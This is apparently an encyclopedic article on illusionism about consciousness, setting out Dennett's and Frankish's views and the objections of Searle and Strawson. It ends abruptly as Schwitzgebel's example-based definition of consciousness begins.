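# Objections to illusionism about consciousness: Searle, Strawson and Schwitzgebel against Dennett and Frankish

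## What illusionism about consciousness claims

Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life, does not exist, but that the human brain makes it seem to exist. Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991) is its best-known defence, and Keith Frankish named the view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). John Searle and Galen Strawson objected to Dennett that an illusion of experience would itself be an experience. Eric Schwitzgebel later looked for a definition of consciousness with so few contestable assumptions that nobody would need to deny that consciousness exists.

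A pinch on the arm illustrates the idea of the phenomenal. Nerves in the skin fire, and the person pulls the arm away, attends to the spot, winces, and remembers who did it. A physiologist or psychologist could describe each of these events. But the pinch also hurts, and many philosophers think that the way it feels is something over and above these events. In the phrase Thomas Nagel made famous, there is something it is like to feel the pinch.

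Philosophers call such felt qualities phenomenal properties, or qualia. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) listed four features that traditionally set them apart. On this view, qualia are ineffable, meaning that no description can convey exactly how the pinch hurts. They are intrinsic, meaning that they belong to the pain itself, regardless of what it causes, and cannot be analysed into parts. They are private, so no outside test could detect them. Finally, the person who has them is directly aware of them.

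Properties like these fit badly into science. The philosopher David Chalmers called the task of explaining how a brain comes to have them the "hard problem". The "easy" problems are to explain how the brain does things such as discriminate, remember and report. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that behaves exactly as a human does but has no phenomenal consciousness. If such a being is possible, then a complete account of behaviour and brain function would leave open whether anyone feels anything.

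### What illusionists deny and what they keep

Illusionists accept that a pinch causes pain but deny that the pain has any phenomenal property. Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, separates pain in the functional sense, a complex bodily and mental reaction to harm, from pain in the phenomenal sense, a simple subjective awfulness distinct from every reaction. He rejects the simple awfulness but accepts the reaction, and he keeps the word "suffering". He compares this to Hippocrates denying that epilepsy was a divine affliction while accepting that people had seizures. He treats sights and emotions the same way. In 1988, Dennett had already granted that conscious experience is real and has properties, while denying that any of them is special in the way philosophers took qualia to be.

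Frankish uses the word "consciousness" inclusively, for the states that people ordinarily call conscious, whatever their nature turns out to be. He and the phenomenal realists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness exists, agree that there is consciousness in this sense.

Many physicalists hold a milder view that is easy to confuse with Frankish's. They accept that feels are real and say only that introspection misrepresents them, making ordinary physical properties seem private and ineffable. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and reserves "illusionism" for the strong claim that there are no feels at all. To mark the difference, he coined the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a physical, non-phenomenal property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. In the case of the pinch, it would be whatever feature of the brain's state causes introspection to represent a hurting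 feel. According to illusionism, experiences have quasi-phenomenal properties and no phenomenal ones.

It follows that humans are zombies in the technical sense. Frankish accepts this, but he rejects the usual picture of a zombie as a creature in which "all is dark inside". A zombie would have the same introspective mechanisms as a human and would represent its own pains to itself in the same way, so it would have an inner life if an inner life consists in that kind of self-awareness.

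Frankish also does not want people to stop talking about how things feel. Someone who leaves a performance of *King Lear* saying that Lear's anguish was heart-breaking is talking about a fictional anguish, not the actor's gestures, and the remark makes sense even though there was no real anguish on the stage. Frankish thinks we should understand everyday talk about how things feel in the same way, though he adds that most people are like naïve theatregoers who take the play for real.

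### Dennett's case

Dennett's main target was what he called the Cartesian Theater, a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer to watch. In *Précis of Consciousness Explained*, Dennett (1993) complains that modern materialists rejected Descartes' immaterial soul but kept the theater. In his Multiple Drafts model, many specialist circuits work in parallel, each settling some piece of content at its own time and place. The model has no single stream of consciousness and no final presentation to an observer.

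Dennett denies qualia most plainly in a dialogue with Otto, an invented critic whose lines he took from real discussions. They are looking at red lines on a white page that make viewers see a glowing pinkish ring, although there is no pink on the page. Otto concedes that the ring isn't on the page but insists that there really seems to be one, and asks what that seeming ring is. Dennett replies that Otto's brain has judged that something pink is there, and that "there is no such phenomenon as really seeming" in addition to that judgement. When Otto protests that there seems to be more to phenomenology than judgement, Dennett agrees that there seems to be, but says the crux is that it doesn't follow that there is.

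Dennett supports illusionism partly with cases where people misjudge their own experience. Someone who enters a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe sees at once that they are all Marilyns. The eye can bring only one or two of them into sharp focus in that time, so the rest must reach the brain as blurs. Dennett thinks it almost certain that the brain never fills in the missing portraits and simply registers "more Marilyns". Such cases make it plausible that people overestimate how much detail their experience contains. They bear less directly on whether experience has any felt quality. Frankish separates the question of how extensive experience is from the question of what its nature is, but he argues that error about its extent lends some support to the idea of error about its nature.

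In *Qualia Disqualified*, a chapter of his 1991 book, Dennett goes further and imagines a robot that has stored the red of the American flag as number 163. Its camera registers Santa Claus's suit as red number 172, so it subtracts and concludes that Santa's red is somewhat deeper. Dennett claims that a human who compares the two reds from memory does the same kind of thing, with a vastly richer set of associations and biases. He expects the reader to say that the robot has no qualia, and concludes that we have none either. A reader who is sure of having qualia can instead conclude that the comparison between human and robot is wrong.

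The method that accompanies illusionism is heterophenomenology, meaning the phenomenology of another person. The investigator collects people's reports about their experience, works out what they believe about it, and treats those beliefs as data to explain, without assuming that they are true. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, gives the example of an experiment in which subjects decided whether two drawings showed the same solid object. They said they rotated one of them in their mind's eye. Roger Shepard tested this by timing them, and found that answers took longer in proportion to the angle of rotation, at roughly 60 degrees a second. Rival psychologists continued to argue about what the timings meant. Dennett says that if people believe in experiences they do not have, it is the beliefs that need explaining.

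Dennett makes the same point about consciousness as a whole by comparing it with stage magic. In *Explaining the "Magic" of Consciousness* (2003), he borrows an observation from Lee Siegel, who wrote a book about Indian conjurors. When people asked whether the book was about real magic, Siegel said no, it was about conjuring tricks. People therefore use "real magic" to mean a kind that does not exist, and exclude the kind that conjurors can perform. Dennett sees the same habit in responses to theories of consciousness. When a theory shows how a collection of ordinary brain processes could account for consciousness, people object that this is not real consciousness.

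Dennett also compares the hard problem to a particular card trick. Ralph Hull, a card magician from Ohio, baffled fellow professionals for years with what he called "The Tuned Deck". The word "The" led them to look for a single secret, but Hull performed a different familiar trick each time they tested a guess. Dennett suggests that "the" hard problem is similarly a bundle of easy problems under a single name. He admits that he cannot prove this, and adds that Chalmers cannot prove the opposite. The analogy shows how people could come to believe in a leftover mystery where there was none, but it is not evidence that they have done so.

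### Frankish's three options

Frankish argues more by elimination. Suppose someone appears to move objects by thought alone. We could accept the power as real and revise physics to make room for it, or accept it as real and explain it by known forces, or deny that it is real and look for the trick. He finds the same choices open for phenomenal consciousness:

- Radical realists accept that it is real and think that only a major theoretical innovation could explain it, if anything can. Dualists belong here, as do those who appeal to new physics.
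- Conservative realists accept that it is real and expect to explain it in physical terms with something like present-day cognitive science. Most physicalist theories are of this kind.
- Illusionists agree with the radicals that phenomenal properties would be deeply anomalous, agree with the conservatives that science needs no upheaval, and conclude that there are no such properties.

Frankish objects to radical realism first on the general principle that science should not make drastic changes where modest ones will do, especially when human introspection is the only reason for them. His second objection concerns causation. We ordinarily think that people avoid pinches because pinches hurt. But if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a non-physical hurt isn't needed to cause the avoidance. Some radical realists, including Strawson, reply that phenomenal properties belong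 to the basic stuff of the physical world and so take part in all its causes. Frankish doubts that this works, and he considers it a major drawback that it makes all physical causation phenomenal.

Conservative realism avoids that trouble, but Frankish considers it unstable. Its defenders usually grant that feels are not private, intrinsic or ineffable. If all that remains is a physical property that people misrepresent as a feel, the view becomes illusionism. If something genuinely "feely" remains, conservatives must explain how it can be physical. Frankish suspects that their theories succeed only by explaining something else. For instance, a theory that the brain perceives its own states may explain why people would judge that those states have an inner quality, without giving any reason to think they do.

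This is a challenge more than a refutation. Frankish doubts that anyone can meet it, but he allows that physicalists may resist by accepting an explanatory gap between the brain and how experience feels. Others, he remarks, may prefer "an explicable illusion to an inexplicable reality". Illusionism also has its own problem with causation, since a property that nothing has cannot make anyone pull an arm away. In the 2016 article, Frankish suggested that phenomenal properties have effects in the way that fictional characters do. *Delusions of consciousness* (Blackmore, 2016) counts nearly twenty responses to the article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. In his reply to them, *Not Disillusioned* (2016), Frankish conceded that he had put this point loosely, and that the effects come from representations of phenomenal properties.

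His positive argument starts from the claim that when something resists physical explanation and shows up from only one point of view, the simplest hypothesis is usually that it is an illusion. Phenomenal properties fit that description, so he concludes that if there is even a remote possibility that we are wrong about them, we should infer that we are. He argues that we could be wrong because a mind can think about, remember or report a property only by representing it, and representations can be false. The argument depends heavily on this last premise, which realists who think we know our own experience more directly do not accept.

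### The illusion problem and the Penrose triangle

If there are no phenomenal properties, nobody has to explain how the brain produces them, and the hard problem no longer arises. Frankish replaces it with what he calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem to have phenomenal properties and why the impression is so strong. The inner representations that create the illusion must not have phenomenal properties themselves, or the theory would reintroduce the properties it was meant to eliminate. So "illusion" has a functional meaning. As Frankish puts it in 2024, to be under the illusion of a feel is to react as one would if one were really introspecting it, which includes being disposed to believe that it is there.

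The model for such an illusion comes from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a drawing of a solid figure that could not exist in three-dimensional space. Richard Gregory built an ungainly open structure that looks just like a solid Penrose triangle from exactly one angle. The structure, which Humphrey calls the Gregundrum, is real, but people who look at it from that angle see a triangle that does not exist. Illusionists compare the Gregundrum to a brain state with its quasi-phenomenal property, the special angle to introspection, and the impossible triangle to the phenomenal property. A neuroscientist who examined the brain state from outside would find something complicated and unremarkable, but the person who has it is aware of it only through introspection and takes it for a simple, private feeling of pain.

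The example also helps explain how a concept could be so wrong and still be useful. Frankish points out that the quickest way to tell whether an object is a Gregundrum is to see whether it produces the illusion. A viewer whose visual system mistakes Gregundra for impossible triangles can identify them reliably, and could hardly do so by their true shape. Similarly, the concept of a hurting feel might pick out a messy set of brain states that matter to the organism, while misdescribing every one.

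The comparison is also weaker because anyone who doubts the triangle can walk round it, whereas introspection gives people only one view of their experience. Learning the theory doesn't make the impression go away either, although the same is true of some visual illusions. François Kammerer, one of the commentators on the 2016 article, noted that people easily understand that a triangle might be unreal, but find it hard even to make sense of the idea that their consciousness is.

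Frankish admitted in 2016 that illusionists had only vague sketches of a solution to the illusion problem. He later suggested that the brain monitors the many adjustments a stimulus sets off, in attention, motivation, emotion and so on, and builds a simplified model of them. The model helps people manage their reactions and tell others about them. It also gives people the impression that the stimulus has produced a single, meaningful quality in them. This is a hypothesis about a mechanism, and a full solution would still have to explain why the impression takes the form it does.

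### How common the view is

Survey data suggest that few philosophers accept illusionism. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. Of the 1,020 who gave a usable answer on consciousness, 4.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards eliminativism, compared with 33 per cent for functionalism and 22 per cent for dualism, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Eliminativism was the closest option to illusionism, but the match is poor, because Frankish avoids that label and an illusionist who explains conscious states by what they do could equally have chosen functionalism. On a separate question, 30 per cent said that there is no hard problem and 62 per cent said that there is one. The 30 per cent presumably includes many conservative realists, so it is better treated as a rough upper limit on the share of illusionists than as an estimate.

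## Searle and Strawson against Dennett

Searle attacked Dennett's position in 1995, and Strawson did so in 2018. Both relied on the same short argument:

1. It seems to me that I have experiences.
2. For an experience to seem present is already to have an experience.
3. So experience exists.

Illusionists accept the first step in some sense, since they also say that people seem to have phenomenal experiences. The second step makes experience an exception to the rule that things can differ from how they seem. A straight stick can look bent when it is half in water, but Searle and Strawson hold that a person who seems to have an experience does have one. If that is right, anyone who calls experience an illusion has already admitted that experience exists.

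### The pinch and the sunset

Searle reviewed *Consciousness Explained* in The New York Review of Books in November 1995. He asked readers to pinch their left forearm and consider three events that follow. Neurons fire in sequence from the skin up the spine to the thalamus and the cortex. A few hundred milliseconds later, the person feels a mild pain. The person also acquires a disposition to behave in certain ways, such as answering "yes" if asked whether they felt anything. The nerve signals cause the pain and the pain causes the disposition, but in Searle's view the pain itself is the feeling.

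Searle holds that such feelings are the data a theory of consciousness has to explain. He says that Dennett keeps the first and third events but replaces the second with "discriminative states", which let the brain respond differently to different pressures, much as a pressure gauge does. Searle concludes that Dennett "denies the existence of the data".

Searle considers the reply that science might show pains to be illusions, as it showed that the sun only appears to sink below the horizon while the earth turns. He answers that astronomers explained the appearance of a sunset without denying it. He argues that an illusionist about pain cannot do the same, because "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". But Dennett also accepts an appearance of a kind. He accepts that people judge that they are in a state with a felt quality, and he tries to explain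 why they do. The sunset comparison counts against him only if an appearance of pain must itself be felt.

Searle does not regard phantom limb pain as a counterexample to the second step. A patient who feels pain in a toe after losing the whole leg is, in his view, mistaken about the pain's location. He thinks a milder version of this mistake is common. In sciatica, stimulation of a nerve in the spine makes the leg hurt, although nothing in the leg corresponds to the pain. He even holds that the pain of the pinch occurs in the brain's image of the body, not in the arm. The person is right about being in pain in all of these cases, so Searle can accept that people make many mistakes about their experiences and still claim that the experiences exist.

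### Two senses of "objective"

Searle also wanted to explain how an intelligent person could deny something so obvious. He attributed two assumptions to Dennett: that science always works from the third-person point of view, and that nothing exists unless science can verify it from that point of view. A felt pain exists only for the person who has it, so these assumptions imply that it doesn't exist. Searle thought this reasoning confused two senses of "objective".

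In the epistemic sense, "objective" and "subjective" describe statements. A statement is objective if whether it is true does not depend on anyone's attitudes. Searle's example is the statement that Van Gogh died in the south of France, which is objective even though it is false (he died near Paris). The claim that Van Gogh was a better painter than Renoir is epistemically subjective because it depends at least partly on taste. In the ontological sense, the words describe things. Mountains are objective because they exist whether or not anyone experiences them, while pains are subjective because they exist only when someone feels them.

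Searle argues that science needs objectivity only in the epistemic sense. It is an objective fact that many people have back pain, and doctors study and treat it, even though each pain exists only as somebody's feeling. He says that if a definition of science forbids studying such things, we should change the definition.

The distinction is sound, and it blocks any argument that goes straight from the objectivity of science to the non-existence of feelings. It is less clear that Dennett argued that way. In one of the passages Searle quotes against him, Dennett goes on to say that scientists can study mental events even if the events are not among their data. His book also contains arguments against qualia that don't start from the objectivity of science. He describes people who have learned to like beer. Some say that the taste has changed, and others say that it tastes the same but they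 now enjoy it. Dennett argues that a drinker who claims to be picking out a taste independent of these changing reactions is fooling himself.

Searle has better grounds for the charge of verificationism. Dennett compares qualia that have no physical effects to undetectable gremlins in a car engine, and suggests that everyone is a verificationist about such things. This is a good objection to people who believe in such qualia, but not to Searle, who says that pains cause people to react.

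### Dennett's letter and the question of intuition

Dennett replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in December 1995. Much of the letter concerns the Chinese Room, Searle's argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, but Dennett also makes two points about experience.

First, Dennett thinks that consciousness will remain a mystery until someone shows that an obvious-looking intuition is false. His candidate is the conviction that we know what we're talking about when we speak of *that feeling*, which the pinch causes and which then causes the reaction. Searle's demonstration with the forearm depends on the reader sharing this conviction.

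Dennett also argued that researchers on consciousness already use heterophenomenology, whether or not they call it that, and do not need Searle's "ontological subjectivity". One of them was the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, whose work Searle had praised in the same review. Edelman's theory was that consciousness arises when many maps in the brain exchange signals with each other and with a memory system that records what the organism values. Searle objected that a brain could have all of this and still be unconscious. Dennett replied that no scientific theory could be about Searle's kind of consciousness.

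In his rejoinder, Searle said that he had since been in touch with Edelman and with Francis Crick, whom Dennett had also claimed as an ally, and that this had confirmed his view that neither denied conscious experience. Searle and Dennett could both be largely right, because an experimenter can use heterophenomenology and still believe that felt experiences lie behind people's reports. Scientists' methods therefore don't settle whether such experiences exist. Dennett's retort about Edelman is harder to dismiss. If every description of what a brain does leaves open whether anyone feels anything, Searle needs to explain what a successful theory would look like. He says only that it would tell us exactly how brain processes cause feelings.

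Searle also rejected Dennett's claim that the dispute was about intuitions. An intuition, in Dennett's sense, is something people feel inclined to believe but that can turn out false. Relativity overturned intuitions about space and time, and neurobiology overturned the intuition that a pain in the arm is literally in the arm. But each correction depended on a difference between how things seemed and how they were. Searle argued that there is no such difference in whether one is conscious at all, so the existence of feelings is not an intuition that anyone could refute.

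This reply assumes the second step of the argument, so it gives Dennett, who does not accept that step, no new reason to agree that the existence of feelings is more than an intuition. Searle himself wrote that ordinary arguments may never convince someone who denies consciousness, and that he could only remind readers of their own experience. He included the exchange in his book *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1997).

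### Strawson's history of the denial

Strawson made the same objection in "The Consciousness Deniers", published in *The New York Review of Books* in March 2018. He calls the denial of conscious experience the silliest claim ever made, and says that every known religious belief is, by comparison, only slightly less sensible than the belief that grass is green. He supports the objection with the case of someone hypnotised to feel intense pain. An onlooker might call the pain illusory because the body is undamaged, but Strawson replies that "to seem to feel pain is to be in pain".

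Much of the essay is a history of how philosophers came to this view. It begins with behaviourism in psychology, usually dated to a 1913 paper by John Watson. Psychologists had found reports from introspection too vague to measure, so they decided to study only behaviour. Strawson thinks this was a good rule for experiments, but that philosophers turned it into a claim about what exists, namely that consciousness is nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. In *A hundred years of consciousness*, a longer version of the essay, Strawson (2019) points out that even the leading behaviourist B. F. Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but objected that they were irrelevant to his kind of analysis. The philosopher Brian Farrell, by contrast, suggested in 1950 that the notion of experience resembled the notion of witchcraft in a society about to give it up.

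Strawson's second cause is a mistake about naturalism, the view that everything that exists is part of nature. He thinks some philosophers reasoned that everything that exists is natural, everything natural is physical, and experience cannot be physical, so there is no experience. Strawson accepts the first two claims and rejects the third. He argues that physics describes the structure of matter in numbers and equations, but not what matter is in itself, so nobody knows enough about the physical to rule out that some of it is experience. He takes this point from Bertrand Russell, who made it in 1927, and finds it odd that modern materialists side with Descartes instead.

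The point about physics is a serious reply to anyone who denies experience only because it could not be physical. It does not answer Frankish's claim that introspection works by representing things, and so can misrepresent them. Strawson's history also covers a great many people, because he counts as a denier anyone who fully subscribes to functionalism, the view that a state is a pain because of what causes it and what it causes. Functionalism was far more popular than eliminativism in the PhilPapers survey, so most functionalists evidently don't think they have denied anything.

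Strawson jokingly compares the theory that consciousness is just behaviour to the theory that it is just pizza. Someone who holds the pizza theory formally accepts that consciousness exists, because pizza exists. But we know what experience is like, and we know it isn't pizza, so the theory denies consciousness while keeping the word. Strawson thinks the behaviour theory does the same. He admits that this begs the question, meaning that it assumes what he is supposed to prove, but says that begging the question is sometimes the correct response. The comparison will persuade readers who are already as sure that a pain is more than a set of reactions as they are that it isn't pizza. A functionalist is not sure that a pain is more than a set of reactions, and can point out that pizza, unlike a reaction to injury, has nothing to do with why people cry out.

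Strawson bases all this on his claim that "the having is the knowing", meaning that anyone who has an experience already knows what experience is, through direct acquaintance with it. He does not think this acquaintance reveals everything about an experience, since nobody feels its neural side. If someone asks what conscious experience is, he suggests telling them that they know from their own case, and perhaps giving them a sharp kick as an example. Shenker (2020), in *Denialism*, objects that this does not help someone who hears the phrase "conscious experience" for the first time, because it does not tell them which part of being kicked the phrase refers to.

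### Dennett's answer and the zombies

Dennett replied in April 2018. He wrote that of course consciousness exists, but it isn't what most people think it is. He denied saying that there only seems to be conscious experience. He does deny that there is conscious experience "in the sense that Strawson insists upon", in which people are directly acquainted with qualia. This acquaintance seems real to many who reflect on the matter, but Dennett calls that "a philosopher's illusion". On his account, the illusion is a mistaken belief about experience. A belief about experience is not necessarily itself an experience.

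Dennett then argued that acquaintance was a first step towards a theory, not something Strawson and Russell had simply observed in themselves, and he offered a rival theory. On his account, people form some beliefs about their own experience without effort or noticeable reasoning, so the knowledge feels direct. But they have no special insight into how the brain does this, and they can be wrong. He compared Strawson to cancer patients who think they know something fundamental about their cancer because it is theirs. They do know how it seems to them, but nobody would weigh that against medical research.

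The comparison makes it plausible that someone can have something without knowing its nature. But a tumour can grow for years unfelt and still be found by a scan, whereas Strawson thinks a feeling cannot be hidden in this way. The example therefore does not refute his claim about feelings, but he does need to defend the view that they differ from tumours in this respect. His main support for that view is an appeal to what each reader already knows.

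In his answer, printed below the letter, Strawson argued that a zombie has "consciousness" in Dennett's sense. He quoted from *Consciousness Explained*, where Dennett asks whether zombies are possible and replies, "They're not just possible, they're actual. We're all zombies." A zombie processes the same information as a human but feels nothing. If processing that information is enough for consciousness, Dennett can say that consciousness exists and still hold that nobody feels anything. Strawson compared a zombie to the machine that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *The Terminator*, which feels no pain when someone shoots off its arm.

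Dennett wrote in a footnote to the zombie remark that quoting it out of context would be desperately dishonest. Strawson quotes both the remark and the footnote and says he hopes he has given enough context, but he leaves out two things that matter. In the book, Dennett says in the next sentence that nobody is conscious "not in the systematically mysterious way" that would allow consciousness to have no effects. And when Strawson quotes Dennett's definition, on which there is nothing it is like to be a zombie but "it just seems that way to observers", he stops before a parenthesis in which Dennett includes the zombie itself among the observers. Dennett's zombie is therefore under the same illusion about itself as a human is.

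In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies*, Dennett (1995) uses the word "zimbo" for a zombie that can form beliefs about its own states. He argues that any zombie that behaved as humans do would have to be a zimbo, because otherwise it could not answer questions about what its last experience was like. A zimbo would dread pain, complain about it, remember it as awful and wonder why it had to hurt so much. Dennett thinks that people who find zombies easy to imagine are picturing something simpler. He compares them to someone who claims to imagine removing a person's health while leaving every organ working perfectly. He concludes that any further difference between a zimbo and a conscious being is illusory.

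By this standard, the Terminator is a bad example of a zombie, because a machine that takes no notice of losing an arm does not behave like a human. But the explanation does not resolve Strawson's complaint, because Strawson believes there is a further fact about whether the zimbo feels anything, and Dennett says there isn't. "We're all zombies" is a provocative way of putting that, but the disagreement is real.

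### Who misreads whom

Shenker argues that Searle and Strawson both attack a view that Dennett doesn't hold. She reads him as making a claim about knowledge, that people's reports about their own minds are unreliable. She cites his work with Marcel Kinsbourne on small lights that flash in quick succession. People report seeing a single spot move through the empty space between the lights. Dennett and Kinsbourne suggested that the spot appears only in the report, and that people never experienced it at the time. One could accept this and remain a realist about consciousness.

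It is a fair account of heterophenomenology, but it makes Dennett's view seem milder than it is. Strawson collects passages in which Dennett plainly denies that something exists. In 1993 Dennett called the idea of phenomenal properties over and above functional ones "a multi-faceted illusion", and in 2007 he wrote that "there are no real seemings". Shenker herself notes that he accepted the label "illusionist" in 2016. Searle and Strawson are therefore right on the main point, which is that Dennett denies the existence of what they mean by consciousness. When he says that "of course, consciousness exists", he is using the word for something else.

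Searle and Strawson are less reliable on the details. Searle took Dennett's "How could anyone deny that!? Just watch" as an admission that he denied the existence of feelings. But in Dennett's letter, the remark follows a description of the conviction that we know what we're talking about when we talk about a quale, and denying that is narrower than denying feelings. Strawson says that Dennett first allowed that people really seem to have qualia, then rejected real seemings in 2007. But Dennett had already told Otto in 1991 that there is no such thing as really seeming, so he did not change his position in 2007.

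Dennett also misreads Strawson. In his letter, Dennett compares Strawson to someone who watches a magician saw a lady in half and proposes time travel or "real magic" before looking for the trick. But Strawson holds that experience consists entirely of events in the brain, and he proposes no new physics. Dennett never answers Strawson's argument that physics leaves open what the inner nature of matter is.

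Dennett remarked in 2003 that people working on consciousness often talk past each other, like Abbott and Costello in "Who's on First?", but that some of their differences are real. The disagreement over the second step of the argument is one of these, and neither exchange resolves it. Dennett says that seeming to have qualia is a mistaken judgement, while Strawson says that seeming to have them is already having them, and each assumes his own account of seeming.

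Searle and Strawson both later reworded the second step. In November 1995 Searle wrote of it seeming to someone exactly as if they were having conscious experiences. In December he added "consciously": "If it consciously seems to me that I am conscious, then I am conscious." Strawson's "to seem to feel pain" became "truly to seem to feel pain" in 2019. These additions make the second step very hard to deny. But the first step must then be that people consciously, or truly, seem to have experiences, and Dennett does not grant that in the sense Searle and Strawson need.

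## The meaning of seeming, and Schwitzgebel's innocent definition of consciousness

Searle and Strawson hold that an experience cannot seem present unless someone is having one. Whether they are right depends on what "seem" means. Suppose it seems to Anna that she is having a greenish experience, the kind people have when they look at grass. This could mean that something in her mind has a greenish feel. In this phenomenal sense, Searle and Strawson are trivially right, as Frankish accepts. It could also mean that Anna's introspection represents her as having a greenish experience, and she judges that she is having one. Representations can be false, so in this representational sense it could seem to Anna that she is having the experience when she isn't.

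Realists often reply that a representation of a feel would need a feel of its own, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) still lists this as an objection to illusionism. Frankish answers that what a representation is about depends on its causes and its role in the mind. The word "green" means green even when printed in black ink, and he thinks an inner representation of a greenish feel need not be greenish either. Derk Pereboom prefers to say that the representation does seem to have a feel, but that this is a further illusion. This could lead to a regress, but Frankish points out that mental states seem to have feels only when someone introspects them, and people can introspect their own introspection only so far.

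Another version of the objection appeals to cautious reports about how things seem. If Anna isn't sure that there is a green patch on the wall, she can say that there seems to be one. She can't retreat again and say that there seems to seem to be one, so her report looks immune to correction. Frankish agrees that we have no everyday way to correct such reports. He borrows Dennett's comparison with a storyteller, who has the same kind of authority over a story. Nobody can correct a novelist about the colour of her hero's eyes, even though the hero doesn't exist.

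These replies show that representational seeming is coherent, but it is harder to show that such seeming could account for everything people find when they attend to a pain or a colour.

### Can beliefs be rich enough?

Jesse Prinz, who thinks that phenomenal properties are real and physical, asked what the illusion is made of. If it consists of phenomenal states, illusionists have eliminated nothing. If it consists of beliefs, it seems too coarse, because we can see far more shades of green than we have beliefs about. Frankish suspects that beliefs account for more of the illusion than we imagine, but he denies that it must consist of beliefs alone. Anna's visual system already represents the exact shade of the grass, and a functional theory can describe how. Introspection could use that detail by representing a feel as the one that goes with this visual content.

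Frankish admits that this is hand-waving. The kind of illusion also affects how much an illusionist has to explain. Kammerer, in *How Rich is the Illusion of Consciousness?*, distinguishes a "rich" illusion, in which the brain activates an incorrect representation, from a "sparse" one, in which the representation is incomplete and leads people to wrong judgements. If the illusion is sparse, the brain may never represent most of the richness that Prinz wants explained.

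In *Illusionism's discontent*, Balog doubts that people could represent feels if there were none. We can think about unicorns because we can combine the concepts of a horse and a horn. But the concept someone forms by attending to a headache doesn't seem to be made from other concepts. Balog thinks that it contains the headache itself, which is why it gives such a direct grasp of how the headache feels. She argues that if no headache has a feel, either it is a miracle that people can think about such feels, or their concepts of them are meaningless "mental junk".

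Frankish replies that containing a thing is not enough to represent it, since putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. He also suggests that these concepts have more structure than they appear to. A credulous spectator at a séance might point and say "that kind of ectoplasm". She has recognised something real, but she thinks of it as a substance that doesn't exist. Similarly, Anna might recognise a certain state of her brain and think of it as a simple, private feel. This answers the charge that illusionism needs a miracle, but it doesn't explain how people come to think of their brain states in that way, which Frankish accepts is a major challenge.

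### Why illusionism sounds contradictory

Many people find illusionism absurd as well as false. Kammerer, in *Can you believe it?*, calls the task of explaining this the illusion meta-problem, and argues that existing illusionist theories neglect it. His own solution, from his 2016 commentary on Frankish, is that people are born with a simple theory of how minds get information, and that this theory shapes introspection. Slightly simplified, it leads to a contradiction as follows:

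1. A person has a deceptive experience of something when it affects her mind exactly as an accurate experience would, but the thing is absent. Someone who hallucinates a lake is in the same state of mind as someone who sees one.
2. A deceptive experience of pain would therefore affect her mind exactly as an accurate experience of pain does.
3. Nobody can have an accurate experience of pain without being in pain. So if her mind is in exactly that state, she is in pain.
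4. The pain is then both present and absent, which is impossible.

If Kammerer is right, the contradiction comes from the everyday concept of illusion and has no bearing on whether the brain misrepresents itself. Illusionists can avoid it by using a technical concept, in which an illusion is a false representation that the mind produces systematically and that persists whatever the person believes.

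Kammerer adds that if a theory predicts that people will find it absurd, this reaction should not count against it, provided there are good independent reasons to accept it. Those reasons are needed because people would also find illusionism absurd if it were wrong. His account weakens the argument from intuition but does not itself support illusionism, and Frankish agrees.

### Direct awareness

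Martine Nida-Rümelin rejects the assumption that we know our experiences by representing them. She argues that if being in pain and being aware of being in pain are the same thing, then there is no separate act of awareness that could get the pain wrong, and so there is "no room for any kind of illusion". The conclusion does follow from that premise, which is a version of what philosophers call acquaintance, a direct awareness of one's own experience that involves no representation and so cannot err.

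Frankish cannot see how a physical property could reveal itself in this way to a physical system, so he concludes that our sense of being acquainted with our experiences is part of the illusion. He acknowledges that this won't persuade Nida-Rümelin, who is not a physicalist. His better argument is that acquaintance could not give realists the certainty they want. Even if Strawson is acquainted with his pain, his belief that he is acquainted with it and everything he writes about it come from representations, which can be false even if acquaintance itself is certain.

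Prinz tried to give acquaintance a physical basis. He suggested that the brain states that make up an experience are directly available to thought, without needing a second state to represent them. Frankish objects that Anna would learn about the grass from having access to a state that represents it, but he doesn't see how she would learn what the state is like in itself.

Anna Giustina offers a further defence, arguing that a basic form of introspection gives infallible knowledge of how experience appears. Beghetto (2023), in *The Realist Dilemma*, replies that "infallible" must mean one of two things here. On the first meaning, illusionism remains a coherent possibility, and on the second, basic introspection does not give infallible knowledge. Beghetto concludes that realists cannot dismiss illusionism before looking at the evidence. They can still argue that the evidence favours realism.

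### Change blindness

Dennett uses change blindness to test how much authority people have over their own qualia. In the experiments, a picture appears repeatedly, with a brief masking image between appearances. A colour in the picture keeps shifting, and viewers can fail to notice even after many shifts, although their visual systems must register the colours at some level. Dennett asks realists to imagine being one of these viewers and to say whether their qualia were changing before they noticed.

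If they answer yes, their qualia can change without their knowing it, and might be doing so all the time. If they answer no, their qualia changed only when they judged that the picture had changed, which makes qualia look like products of judgement, as illusionists claim. If they say they don't know, it is unclear what could settle the question. Dennett concludes that the concept of qualia is hopelessly confused.

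A realist can answer yes and accept that qualia sometimes change without the person noticing. Noticing a change requires comparing the present with a memory, and someone could fail at this while being right about each moment. Searle and Strawson claim certainty that experience exists, which doesn't require certainty about whether it has changed. The dilemma is still a problem for anyone who says that people always know whether their qualia are changing.

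### Inflated and empty concepts

Realists who give up infallibility still have to say what they think exists, and Frankish's objection to conservative realism presents them with a dilemma. If they include features such as privacy in the definition of phenomenal consciousness, probably nothing fits the inflated concept. If they leave those features out, he suspects that the concept no longer picks out anything illusionists deny.

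In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (2016), Schwitzgebel tries to find a concept between the two. He doesn't think consciousness can be defined by breaking it into parts, as "rectangle" can, or by what it does, since researchers disagree about whether it does anything. Synonyms such as "qualia" only bring the dilemma back. So he defines it by example, as someone might explain "furniture" by listing tables, chairs and lamps, and saying that doors, sinks and toys don't count.

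His positive examples cover most of waking life:

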